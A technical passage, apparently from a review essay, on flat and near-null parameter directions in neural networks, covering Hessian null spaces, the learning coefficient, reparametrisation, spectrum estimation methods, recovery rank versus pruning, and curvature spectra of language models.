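Bushnaq and colleagues identify three ways a dataset can make further parameter directions flat. To first order, changing a weight matrix by $\Delta W$ changes an output by $g\cdot(\Delta W\,a)$, where $a$ is the vector of incoming activations and $g$ is the output's gradient with respect to the pre-activations.

The activations that feed a weight matrix $W$ may be linearly dependent, meaning that some fixed nonzero vector $c$ satisfies $c \cdot a(x) = 0$ for every input $x$ in the dataset. Adding a multiple of $c$ to any row of $W$ then leaves every pre-activation unchanged on the dataset. Suppose a layer of 100 activations feeds 50 units, and the activations span only 90 dimensions across the dataset. Each of the 50 rows can then change in 10 independent directions, so 500 of the 5,000 weight dimensions are flat. A neuron that outputs 2 on every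 input would also create a dependence, because a bias acts like a weight on a constant activation of 1. Raising the neuron's weight into a unit in the next layer by 1 and lowering that unit's bias by 2 would leave the unit's pre-activation unchanged.

The backward Jacobians can also be linearly dependent, meaning that some nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $u \cdot g(x) = 0$ for every input and every output number. Adding a multiple of $u$ to any column of $W$ then has no first-order effect on the outputs. If the sensitivities in the example span 45 of the 50 dimensions, this gives 5 × 100 = 500 flat directions. The two sets of flat directions share a 50-dimensional space, so together they span 950 dimensions, not 1,000.

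ReLU neurons may also be synchronised, which means that they are on for the same inputs and off for the same inputs. Let two such neurons in one layer have incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. For any positive $t$, the change

$$w_1 \to w_1 + t\,w_2, \qquad v_2 \to v_2 - t\,v_1$$

preserves the output on the whole dataset. When both neurons are on, the first one's activation grows by $t$ times the second's, and the change to $v_2$ cancels the effect. When both are off, they stay off. The mirror-image change works too, so a synchronised pair has two free directions in addition to its two rescalings. A block of $k$ synchronised neurons has up to $k^2$ in all, or 100 for a block of ten. If every neuron in a layer is synchronised, the matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix, and the layer adds nothing to the number of parameters that matter. Attention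 heads with identical attention patterns allow similar exchanges between their value matrices.

Real networks rarely meet any of these conditions exactly. Activations vary a little in every direction, and most pairs of neurons differ on a few inputs. But a network that nearly meets one of the conditions still has nearly flat directions. If the activations along $c$ have typical size $\sigma$, changing the weights by $t$ along $c$ moves the pre-activations by about $\sigma t$ and raises the loss in proportion to $\sigma^2t^2$.

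### What these sources leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues offer their three sources as a starting point, and the two-neuron network shows that they are not complete. Its two inputs span both input dimensions, the sensitivities $(3,0)$ and $(3,5)$ span both pre-activation dimensions, and the neurons are not synchronised, so none of the three sources applies. Yet the network has two null directions besides the rescalings, each null for one reason on $x$ and for another on $x'$.

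Part of the explanation there is that the dataset has only two inputs. With $n$ inputs and $k$ outputs, the rank of $H$ is at most $nk$, so a network with more than $nk$ parameters must have null directions. Arjevani shows that this argument cannot explain the many near-zero eigenvalues of trained networks in general. They persist when the samples far outnumber the parameters, and even when one averages over the whole data distribution. Weight symmetries do not explain them either.

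Arjevani proposes that a trained network lies close to a reference setting, reached by slightly modifying the architecture or the data, where the Hessian is highly symmetric. That symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or equal. In the real network, the symmetry is slightly broken, which spreads these eigenvalues into the observed clusters. Arjevani analyzes three-layer ReLU networks on simple data in detail but only sketches the transformer case, so the origin of most nearly flat directions in large language models is still uncertain.

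Removing the known sources of flat directions has not yet made language models easier to interpret. Apollo Research rewrote activations in a basis that drops directions with no variance and directions with no effect downstream. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the new features formed clusters that matched the frequencies the network uses in its computation. In GPT-2 small, the interactions between features were no sparser than in a principal-component basis, and the team found no interpretable features. The method did not account for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and the team thinks a method that accounts for it may work better.

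### Why a zero eigenvalue does not prove flatness

$H$ describes the loss only to second order, so it does not capture the change in output that builds up over a longer straight step along a null direction. In the two-neuron network, a step of size $t$ along the first rescaling direction gives a behavioural loss of $11.25\,t^4$. The loss stays at exactly zero along a curved path that starts in the same direction.

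Sometimes there is no flat path even though $H$ is zero. If a network's output is $w^2$, the gradient and $H$ are both zero at $w = 0$, but any change to $w$ changes the output, and the behavioural loss is $\frac12 w^4$.

The flat paths can also cross. A network with two linear layers of one neuron each outputs $w_1w_2$ on the input 1. If both weights start at zero, changing either one alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both does not. The settings with zero loss therefore form a cross, although $H$ at its center is a matrix of zeros, which suggests two free dimensions.

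Degenerate directions from dependent activations are flat at any distance, because moving along them does not change the pre-activations. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that directions from dependent backward Jacobians may be flat only to second order.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory deals with such cases by measuring volume instead of curvature. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss exceeds its value at the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. If the loss rises as $\frac12hw^2$ along some direction, it stays within this limit up to a distance of $\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$, so the region's width shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$. With $N$ such directions, the volume shrinks as $\epsilon^{N/2}$. Along a direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$, the width shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/4}$, and along a flat direction it does not shrink.

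The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent in this relation:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, usually less important, called the multiplicity. Watanabe defined it for a whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the volume to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which makes $\lambda$ a property of one trained network. They interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when one halves the permitted error.

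In *Dead Directions* (2026), Shirodkar gives the rule that a direction along which the loss grows as $t^{2k}$ contributes $1/(2k)$ to the coefficient. An ordinary direction therefore contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4 and a flat one nothing. The contributions add up when the loss is a sum of separate terms, so $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a coefficient of 1. They don't add up for products. In Lau and colleagues' example, $w_1^2w_2^4$, the flatter factor alone sets the coefficient, which is 1/4.

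If $N_{\text{free}}$ of $N$ parameters are free and the rest each contribute a quadratic term, then $\lambda = \frac12(N - N_{\text{free}})$, so $2\lambda$ is the number of parameters that are not free. For the two-neuron network, $2\lambda$ equals the rank of $H$, which is 2 on the original two inputs and 4 on the set of four. In general, the rank of $H$ is only a lower bound on $2\lambda$. For the cross, the rank is 0 but $2\lambda$ is 1, which is consistent with the output depending only on the product of the network's two weights. The standard second-order formula for the volume fails wherever $H$ has a zero eigenvalue. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the formula divides by the square root of the determinant of $H$, which is zero at these points.

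In Watanabe's theory, $2\lambda$ replaces the parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. It is an open question whether $\lambda$ also predicts generalisation for networks trained by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues found suggestive evidence in an image classifier, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated $\lambda$ and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

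Exact values of the learning coefficient are hard to compute, because the only general method uses a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. The main exception is deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues tested an estimate based on random sampling on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and it agreed well with the known values. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, derived the coefficient for networks with polynomial activations. At a typical point, it equals half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetries, but it can be lower at points where the Jacobian loses rank.

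### Counting parameters at a finite scale

The learning coefficient is defined in the limit $\epsilon \to 0$, which makes it awkward for interpretability. A direction with a curvature of $10^{-12}$ counts as a full parameter, although moving along it has no noticeable effect. Shirodkar separates such "sloppy" directions, where the curvature is tiny but nonzero, from "dead" ones, where it is zero. A network trained for a finite time has many small imperfections that an interpreter would prefer to treat as noise.

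Bushnaq and colleagues therefore leave out the limit and define a coefficient at each loss scale:

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

This is the slope of $\log V$ plotted against $\log\epsilon$. They use the behavioural loss to define the effective parameter count as $N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\epsilon)$, and conjecture that a description of the network with no redundancy, accurate to within $\epsilon$, would need that many parameters.

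They illustrate the idea with one parameter and the loss

$$L(w) = c^2w^2 + w^4.$$

Take $c = 0.1$. The two terms are equal at $w = 0.1$, where each is $c^4 = 0.0001$. At greater distances the quartic term dominates, and closer in the quadratic one does. Writing $u$ for the value of $w^2$ at which the loss reaches $\epsilon$, we have $V = 2\sqrt u$, and differentiating gives

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \frac12\cdot\frac{c^2+u}{c^2+2u}.$$

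| Loss scale $\epsilon$ | $V(\epsilon)$ | $\lambda(\epsilon)$ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.617 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0199 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The coefficient rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as the loss scale falls below about $c^4$. (The 2024 paper gives the threshold as $c^{1/4}$, which would be 0.56, but the coefficient is still close to 1/4 at a loss scale of 0.01.) The same weight therefore counts as half a parameter at a coarse scale and a whole one at a fine scale. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of scale as an open problem. They suggest using the variation between networks to set it when several have been trained on the same task from different random starts.

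Whether a nearly flat direction counts toward the coefficient depends on how far the parameter can move as well as on the loss scale. If $L(w) = c^2w^2$ and $w$ can be any number, then $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is 1/2 at every scale, however small $c$ is. But if $c = 0.001$ and $w$ must stay between $-1$ and 1, the loss never exceeds $10^{-6}$, so at a scale of $10^{-4}$ the volume has stopped growing and the coefficient is zero.

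### Flatness depends on the coordinates

Distances in parameter space are partly arbitrary. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to argue against the theory that flat minima explain why networks generalise. The objection applies equally to nearly null directions.

A single ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights $(1, 3)$ has an output gradient of $(3, 1)$ on the input 1, with a squared norm of 10. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives $(10, 0.3)$. The rescaled neuron computes the same function on every input, but its gradient on the input 1 is $(0.3, 10)$, with a squared norm of about 100. For one input, the squared norm is the only nonzero eigenvalue of $H$, so the rescaled neuron appears about ten times as sharp. More extreme rescaling can make it appear arbitrarily sharp. *Flatness and Generalization*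 (2026) makes a similar calculation for a whole dataset, where the mean squared gradient norm is the sum of the eigenvalues.

Volume also fails to measure flatness unless we limit the distance from the minimum. The settings that give the output 3 form the curve $wv = 3$, which extends to infinity, and the strip of low loss around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a low-loss region of infinite volume around it, unless one of the network's weight matrices is zero. All such minima are therefore equally flat when measured by volume.

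This objection doesn't apply to exactly null directions. Rescaling a network turns each null direction into another null direction, so the dimension of the null space stays the same. But rescaling does change how sensitive the output is to other directions. For example, raising the incoming weight changes the output at a rate of 3 in the original neuron and 0.3 in its rescaled twin. A researcher who ignored sensitivities below 1 would therefore dismiss that weight only in the rescaled network, even though both networks compute the same function.

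One remedy is to measure steps relative to the size of the weights. Raising the incoming weight by 1 per cent raises the output by 0.03 in both neurons. Petzka and colleagues use this principle to build a measure of flatness that no neuron-wise or layer-wise rescaling can change. Another remedy is to remove the symmetries first. Dong and Cheng treat all the rescaled and reordered versions of a network as a single point and define curvature on the resulting smaller space, although so far only for networks with one hidden layer. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), which deals with the symmetry of softmax, instead takes the minimum of the measure over all equivalent settings. For the neuron above, for example, the smallest squared norm is 6, when both weights are $\sqrt3$. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes the neuron towards the same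 balanced setting, so training may remove some of the arbitrariness.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, address the related problem of describing the same network with different numbers, such as the logarithm of a weight instead of the weight itself. They point out that curvature always involves a metric $G$, a rule for the length of a step, which people usually leave implicit. Converting $G$ along with everything else leaves the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ unchanged. This makes the results consistent but doesn't determine which $G$ to start with, and the paper doesn't cover symmetries like the neuron's. *Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that the right choice depends on the task, and gives a case where sharp minima are better.

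A metric $G$ that measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions is a poor choice because it gives null directions a length of zero and so has no inverse. For squared error, this $G$ equals $H$, which would make all the remaining directions equally sensitive and erase the difference between relevant and nearly irrelevant ones.

The learning coefficient avoids most of the difficulty. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates cannot alter the exponent, because it stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Changes that are not smoothly invertible can alter it, so the coefficient still depends on how the architecture uses its parameters. In their example, a model mixes two functions in proportions $w^8$ and $1-w^8$. The function at $w=1$ has a coefficient of 1/2 and the one at $w=0$ has 1/16, regardless of which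 function is simpler.

The proof also holds only in the limit $\epsilon \to 0$. At any fixed loss scale, the volume depends on the coordinates, and the effective parameter count can too. Rescaling can therefore change the version of the coefficient that can ignore negligible effects, although it cannot change the original.

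## Measuring the near-null space of trained networks

The behavioural Hessian of the two-neuron network has 36 entries. For a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, the matrix would fill 1.9 petabytes, and nobody could compute all its eigenvectors. Researchers instead estimate its spectrum, the list of its eigenvalues, by computing the product of the matrix with chosen vectors, which they can do without storing the matrix itself.

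### Products instead of a matrix

For a parameter direction $v$, the product with the behavioural Hessian is

$$Hv = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top\big(J(x_i)\,v\big).$$

The bracket contains the rates at which the outputs change along $v$, and multiplying by $J^\top$ turns these rates into a vector in parameter space. In the two-neuron network, if $v$ raises only $W_{11}$, the output changes at a rate of 3 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$. Multiplying each input's gradient by its rate and averaging the results gives $(4.5, 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0)$.

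Automatic differentiation, the standard software for computing gradients, does both steps without storing $J$. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such product takes roughly as much computation as one gradient. On the 22-million-parameter transformer, each product took about a second. A product with a single-parameter direction gives one column of the matrix, so computing all 22 million columns this way would take more than eight months.

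Lanczos iteration finds the largest eigenvalues from far fewer products. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, and removes the part of the result that lies along the starting vector. It then repeats this with what is left, each time removing the overlap with all earlier vectors. After $m$ steps it has $m$ perpendicular vectors, and projecting $H$ onto their span gives an $m \times m$ matrix that is small enough to decompose directly. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of $H$. The largest ones become accurate first because each multiplication by $H$ stretches the components along the stiffest directions the most.

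For the two-neuron network, three Lanczos steps are enough. A random starting vector is the sum of three pieces, one along each of the two sensitive eigenvectors and one in the null space, and multiplying by $H$ keeps it in their span. The small matrix therefore has the eigenvalues 19.57, 4.93 and 0. Each eigenvalue has a weight, the squared length of the corresponding piece of the unit-length starting vector. Over random starts, the weight on zero averages 4/6, the fraction of directions that are null. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses these weights to estimate how many eigenvalues lie in each range without computing each one.

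In long runs, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and false copies of eigenvalues appear. Storing every earlier vector and subtracting the overlaps again at each step corrects this, but the memory needed grows as $mP$ for $m$ steps and $P$ parameters.

Matveev and colleagues applied Lanczos iteration to the matrix of inner products between gradients, $\frac1n JJ^\top$. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $H$ but one row for each output on each image, so 10,000 images of handwritten digits with ten outputs each give 100,000 rows. They computed the 12,000 leading eigenvectors in batches of 1,000, and their experiments on these images took about 150 GPU-hours in total.

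To find flat directions one needs the other end of the spectrum. Huang and colleagues use LOBPCG (locally optimal block preconditioned conjugate gradient), which searches for the $k$ perpendicular directions with the smallest values of

$$\rho(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{v^\top v},$$

the curvature along $v$. Each iteration improves the whole block, using the current directions, the errors $Hv - \rho(v)v$ and the directions of the previous iteration. Time and memory grow as $kP$. A block of 64 directions takes 5.6 gigabytes for the vision transformer. For a network of 4,611 parameters the method is a poor bargain: it took 39 seconds to find 64 directions, while a direct decomposition found all 4,611 in ten.

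LOBPCG can find flat directions by computing the smallest eigenvalues only because the behavioural Hessian has no negative ones. The Hessian of a training loss usually has negative eigenvalues (Huang and colleagues found several hundred in each of the small networks they checked), so its smallest eigenvalues belong to directions along which the loss curves downwards.

The method also doesn't measure the size of the null space. Huang and colleagues compared the transformer's outputs on 512 images with 1,000 output numbers each, which gives at most 512,000 independent constraints on 22 million parameters. At least 21 million dimensions are therefore null, and any 64 of them are just a sample. To extract the flat part of a particular vector $v$, they skip the eigenvectors and compute $(I + H/\mu)^{-1}v$, again using only products of $H$ with vectors. This divides the component along an eigenvector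 with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 + \lambda/\mu$, so flat components stay almost unchanged and stiff ones nearly vanish.

### Where to put the threshold

Rounding error makes it hard to tell a zero eigenvalue from a tiny one, so any count of flat directions needs a cutoff. One choice is to count a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is below some fraction of the largest, $\lambda_1$. Huang and colleagues use fractions between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$, depending on the experiment.

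They tested how much this choice matters on five recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and had learned to hold three bits in memory. With 4,611 parameters each, these were small enough for the full spectrum. The eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap where a cutoff would naturally go. The medians over the five networks are:

| Cutoff as a fraction of $\lambda_1$ | Near-null directions | Share of all directions | Remaining directions |
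|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,701 | 36.9% | 2,910 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,896 | 62.8% | 1,715 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3,684 | 79.9% | 927 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 4,145 | 89.9% | 466 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 4,418 | 95.8% | 193 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 4,565 | 99.0% | 46 |

The percentage of a network's directions that are inert therefore means little without the cutoff. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, doesn't require one. It equals $N$ when $N$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it averages about 23 for these networks. But the largest eigenvalues dominate the ratio, so it doesn't show that the other 4,588 directions are unnecessary.

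With a relative cutoff, the number of near-null directions does not depend on the scale of the outputs. Expressing an output in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every eigenvalue and the cutoff by 10,000, so the count stays the same. But the cutoff depends entirely on the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked the top eigenvalues of the training loss in language models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The eigenvalues rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply early in training. If $\lambda_1$ falls like this while the small eigenvalues stay the same, the cutoff falls too, and fewer directions count as near-null even though the network is no more sensitive to them.

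The alternative is to derive the eigenvalue cutoff from a tolerated change in the outputs. A step of length $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the behavioural loss by about $\frac12\lambda s^2$, so a tolerance of $\epsilon$ admits eigenvalues up to $2\epsilon/s^2$. This cutoff is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the choice of step length and tolerance.

With either kind of cutoff, the limit on the loss applies to every step of the chosen length inside the near-null space, including steps that mix many eigenvectors, because the curvature of a mixture is a weighted average of theirs. Longer steps can exceed this limit. In the recurrent networks, a cutoff of $10^{-3}$ keeps the loss from a step of length 1 below about 0.0054, but moving one unit along all 4,418 near-null directions at once could produce a loss up to 4,418 times as large, even if the quadratic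 approximation still held.

### How many directions a network needs

Matveev and colleagues count relevant directions by rebuilding the network from them. They sort the eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian from stiffest to flattest, and write $\Pi_k$ for the projection onto the first $k$. Starting from a reference point $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, they restore only the part of the trained parameters that lies along these $k$ directions:

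$$\hat\theta_k = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \Pi_k(\theta^* - \theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest $k$ at which the rebuilt network meets a chosen performance standard. The standard can be absolute, such as a maximum test error, or relative, such as 90 per cent of the improvement from the reference point to the trained network.

Their main experiment uses a task of known complexity, in which "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learn to imitate a "teacher" network with ten inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons, ten outputs and random weights. The reference point is zero. Each hidden neuron adds 21 parameters (ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights). The rescaling symmetry makes one combination of these null, so at most 20 independent combinations can affect the output to first order.

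Each neuron added to the student raises the recovery rank by 10.8 directions until the student is as wide as the teacher, and by only 1.7 after that. Estimating the breakpoint from the data, instead of fixing it in advance, gave 9.5 neurons, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.6 to 11.3. Changing the number of inputs or outputs, or adding noise to the training data, gave breakpoints between 9.4 and 10.9. The rank also settles early in training. In students at least as wide as the teacher, it rose by no more than 25 directions after roughly the first quarter of training, while the test error fell by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

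Whether the rank levels off depends on the tolerance, however. When Matveev and colleagues required a much smaller error, the rank kept growing with width, towards the number of directions they had retained (those with eigenvalues of at least $10^{-6}\lambda_1$). They attribute this to the many directions of small but nonzero curvature, which begin to matter at such tolerances and grow in number as the network widens. Some students never met the stricter tolerance within the retained directions, so their ranks may be underestimates.

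On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, from 26,506 in the narrowest network to 152,970 in the widest, though it remained a small fraction of that number. Matveev and colleagues consider this consistent with networks that still lack capacity. But accuracy hardly improved beyond the second-narrowest network (96.7 per cent, against 96.9 for the widest), which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation.

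Two features of the set-up may explain part of the difference. The reference point was the network's random starting weights instead of zero, and the same change made the curve flatten less in the teacher–student experiments. Also, the highest accuracy threshold was 92 per cent, about what a linear classifier achieves, because the 12,000 computed directions did not restore the full accuracy. The MNIST experiment used only one training run per width, so it is weak evidence about whether a harder real task would show a plateau.

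A network can be rebuilt from fewer directions if they are not sorted by eigenvalue alone. If training moved the parameters a distance $c_i$ along eigenvector $i$, leaving that direction out adds an error of about $\frac12\lambda_i c_i^2$. A stiff direction with $\lambda = 20$ and $c = 0.1$ adds 0.1, while a softer one with $\lambda = 2$ and $c = 1$ adds 1, so the softer one should come first. Sorting by $\lambda_i c_i^2$ roughly halved the recovery rank in the teacher–student experiments. Matveev and colleagues still prefer eigenvalue order for their definition, because $\lambda_i c_i^2$ depends on the reference point as well as on the trained network, and it can only rank directions already computed.

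Both orderings rely on a quadratic approximation, which is rough here because a network rebuilt from few directions lies far from the trained one. The approximation overestimated the behavioural loss for small $k$ and gave the right order of magnitude near the recovery rank. For large $k$, it underestimated the loss in students wider than the teacher. In that case, the rebuilt network lacks the trained parameters' components along flat directions, and removing them changes the parameters too much for a quadratic approximation to capture all the effects.

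The recovery rank also depends on the parameter coordinates. Rescaling a ReLU neuron rotates the leading eigenvectors, so two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks. Storing the eigenvectors doesn't by itself compress the network, since each has as many entries as the network has parameters.

### Comparison with pruning

A practical way to test whether parameters are inert is to prune them (set them to zero) and see whether the network still works. Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with three pruning methods, without retraining the network afterwards. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first. Structural pruning removes whole neurons, at each step choosing the one whose removal does the least damage. Optimal Brain Damage uses the Hessian, but only its diagonal.

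In the teacher–student experiments, the number of parameters each method had to keep continued to grow after the student became wider than the teacher, while the recovery rank almost stopped growing. At every width, all three methods kept more parameters than the recovery rank under the ordering that gave the lower rank. On MNIST, they also kept more than the rank under the plain ordering.

For example, suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and have outgoing weights 3 and 2, so the output is $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Deleting the first neuron lowers the output by 60 per cent and deleting the second lowers it by 40 per cent, so a pruning method would keep both. But raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the output. Raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 2 makes them 5 and 0, and the second neuron can then be removed.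 Because this direction changes both weights at once, the redundancy does not show up in the diagonal of the Hessian.

This also suggests that the original comparison was somewhat unfair to pruning, since none of the pruning methods could adjust the surviving weights. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer by least squares after every removal, the number of parameters that structural pruning kept levelled off much as the recovery rank does. The number kept by magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage still rose as the students grew, and all three methods stayed above the rank under the ordering that takes less compute. So the lack of adjustment explains part of the gap, and perhaps most of it when whole neurons are pruned. They did not test Hassibi and Stork's method, which adjusts all the remaining weights at each deletion and would have been a stronger baseline.

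Huang and colleagues made a network's redundancy easier to prune. They moved one of their 64-unit recurrent networks through its near-null space towards settings where as many units as possible had outgoing weights near zero. They could then delete 53 of the 64 units, leaving about 5 per cent of the parameters, and the network still performed the memory task without an error. The original network made mistakes after even the smallest deletion they tried.

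Failure to prune a weight is therefore weak evidence that the network needs it. Successful pruning is better evidence that the network doesn't need the weight, at least on the tested inputs, because setting a weight to zero is a finite change whose effect can be measured without derivatives.

### Width and the number of classes

Huang and colleagues studied how the near-null space changes with the size of a network and the difficulty of its task. They trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used five widths, giving networks of about 76,000 to 2.7 million parameters, and five tasks of between 7 and 100 classes. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained three networks until they classified every training image correctly.

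For these networks they used a cutoff based on output drift, counting a direction as flat if a step of 1 per cent of the length of the whole weight vector raised the behavioural loss by at most 0.05. By the formula above, flat directions can have eigenvalues up to 1,000 divided by the squared length of the weight vector. They call the share of flat directions the effective null fraction. It grew with network width and shrank with the number of classes at every tolerance they tried. Even the narrowest networks on the 100-class task had a large null fraction.

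Both trends partly reflect the numbers of outputs and parameters, though. The probe set had 512 images, so a network with $C$ classes has $512C$ output numbers, and the rank of $H$ cannot exceed that. In the narrowest network, at least 95 per cent of directions must therefore be null with 7 classes, but only 37 per cent with 100. In the widest network with 100 classes, the minimum is 98 per cent. This minimum falls as classes are added and rises with width, whatever the network has learned. Making the task harder while keeping the number of outputs fixed would separate the effect of difficulty from that of output count.

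Huang and colleagues also measured the curvature along the flat directions they followed, divided by the number of images and classes. This curvature rose with the number of classes and fell with width, which is harder to explain by counting than the previous result. On harder tasks, then, there are fewer flat directions, and they are also less flat.

### Spectra of large language models

Most curvature measurements in language models concern the training loss, but one part of the loss Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, also describes how sensitive the network's output is to parameter changes. It is the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation. For next-token prediction with cross-entropy loss, this matrix does not depend on which token was correct. It equals the behavioural Hessian on the same text when output change is measured by KL divergence instead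 of squared difference.

The most detailed spectrum of this kind comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained transformers with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on 10 million tokens of text. Storing the Lanczos vectors for one network took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. As a rule of thumb, $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to $\lambda_1/m^2$, which here is about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. One random starting vector was enough, and using ten times as much text made no significant difference.

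The spectrum often splits into a head of large eigenvalues and a long tail of smaller ones. In networks trained on small or medium batches, the head contains roughly 8,000 eigenvalues, about as many as the vocabulary has tokens, and their eigenvectors lie mostly in the final matrix that produces the logits. An analysis of only the few thousand stiffest directions in such a network would therefore mainly describe its output layer. The tail's eigenvectors are spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters.

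In the tail of the Gauss–Newton matrix's spectrum, the $i$-th eigenvalue falls approximately as $i^{-0.96}$, so lowering the cutoff tenfold would make about eleven times as many directions count as relevant. In the small recurrent networks, the same change roughly doubled the number over most of the range. The near-null space of a language model therefore has no natural boundary either, and its size depends even more on the cutoff. Below the limit of resolution, Meterez and colleagues cannot distinguish a null direction from a very flat one.

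They also checked how far the local description holds. At intervals during training, they replaced the network with its linear approximation and trained that instead. An approximation made 90 per cent of the way through training predicted the fall in the loss to within a tenth for the rest of training, but one made 10 per cent of the way through failed almost at once. This is encouraging for using derivatives on a finished model. However, the result concerns the average loss along the paths that training takes, and a step along a null direction could still behave differently.

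The largest model with a published spectrum is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, which Granziol and Juarev (2026) examined in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They approximate each product by nudging the weights both ways along $v$ and comparing the gradients of the training loss $L$:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

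This finite-difference approximation takes two gradient computations and works on a model whose parameters are split across many GPUs. It is inaccurate when the step $\varepsilon$ is too large, and rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients when $\varepsilon$ is too small. In a model with 160 million parameters, the large outlying eigenvalues were clearly visible only for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$.

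Compute limits allowed only ten Lanczos steps on the 120-billion-parameter model. By the same rule of thumb, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to a hundredth of the largest, so the result contains almost no information about the near-null space. It does show very large negative eigenvalues, which means the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the test text. Measures that need less compute also work on large models, but they don't estimate the spectrum. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) summarises the curvature in a single number, using fewer than ten forward passes, and covers models of up to 7 billion parameters.

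Computing the spectrum layer by layer takes less computation, and Matveev and colleagues suggest restricting their measurement to blocks of parameters to scale it up. Granziol and Juarev tested how much such a restriction loses in a language model with 600 million parameters. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and compared each layer's part of the result with what that layer's own block would give. The relative error averaged 0.94, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors averaged 0.31. A layer's own block therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the squared length of the product, and the rest came from interactions with other layers. Their test used the training loss, so the figure may differ for the behavioural Hessian, but a direction that looks flat within one layer could easily stop being flat when the other layers also change.

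## Why a direction that is flat on average can matter on some inputs

Every spectrum in the previous section comes from a matrix averaged over many inputs. A direction can have a small eigenvalue because it affects the output weakly on every input, or because it affects the output strongly on only a few inputs and the average dilutes the effect.

Take a probe set of 1,000 inputs and three parameter directions at right angles to one another:

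| Direction | Inputs it affects | Curvature on those inputs | Average curvature | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| $c$ | all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A step of 0.1 along $a$ raises the behavioural loss by 0.005 on every input. The same step along $b$ raises it by 0.5 on one input and leaves it unchanged on the other 999, so the average rises by only 0.0005. Direction $b$ is therefore ten times flatter than $a$ on average but a hundred times sharper on the one input it affects. The average also doesn't distinguish $b$ from $c$, which has little effect on any input.

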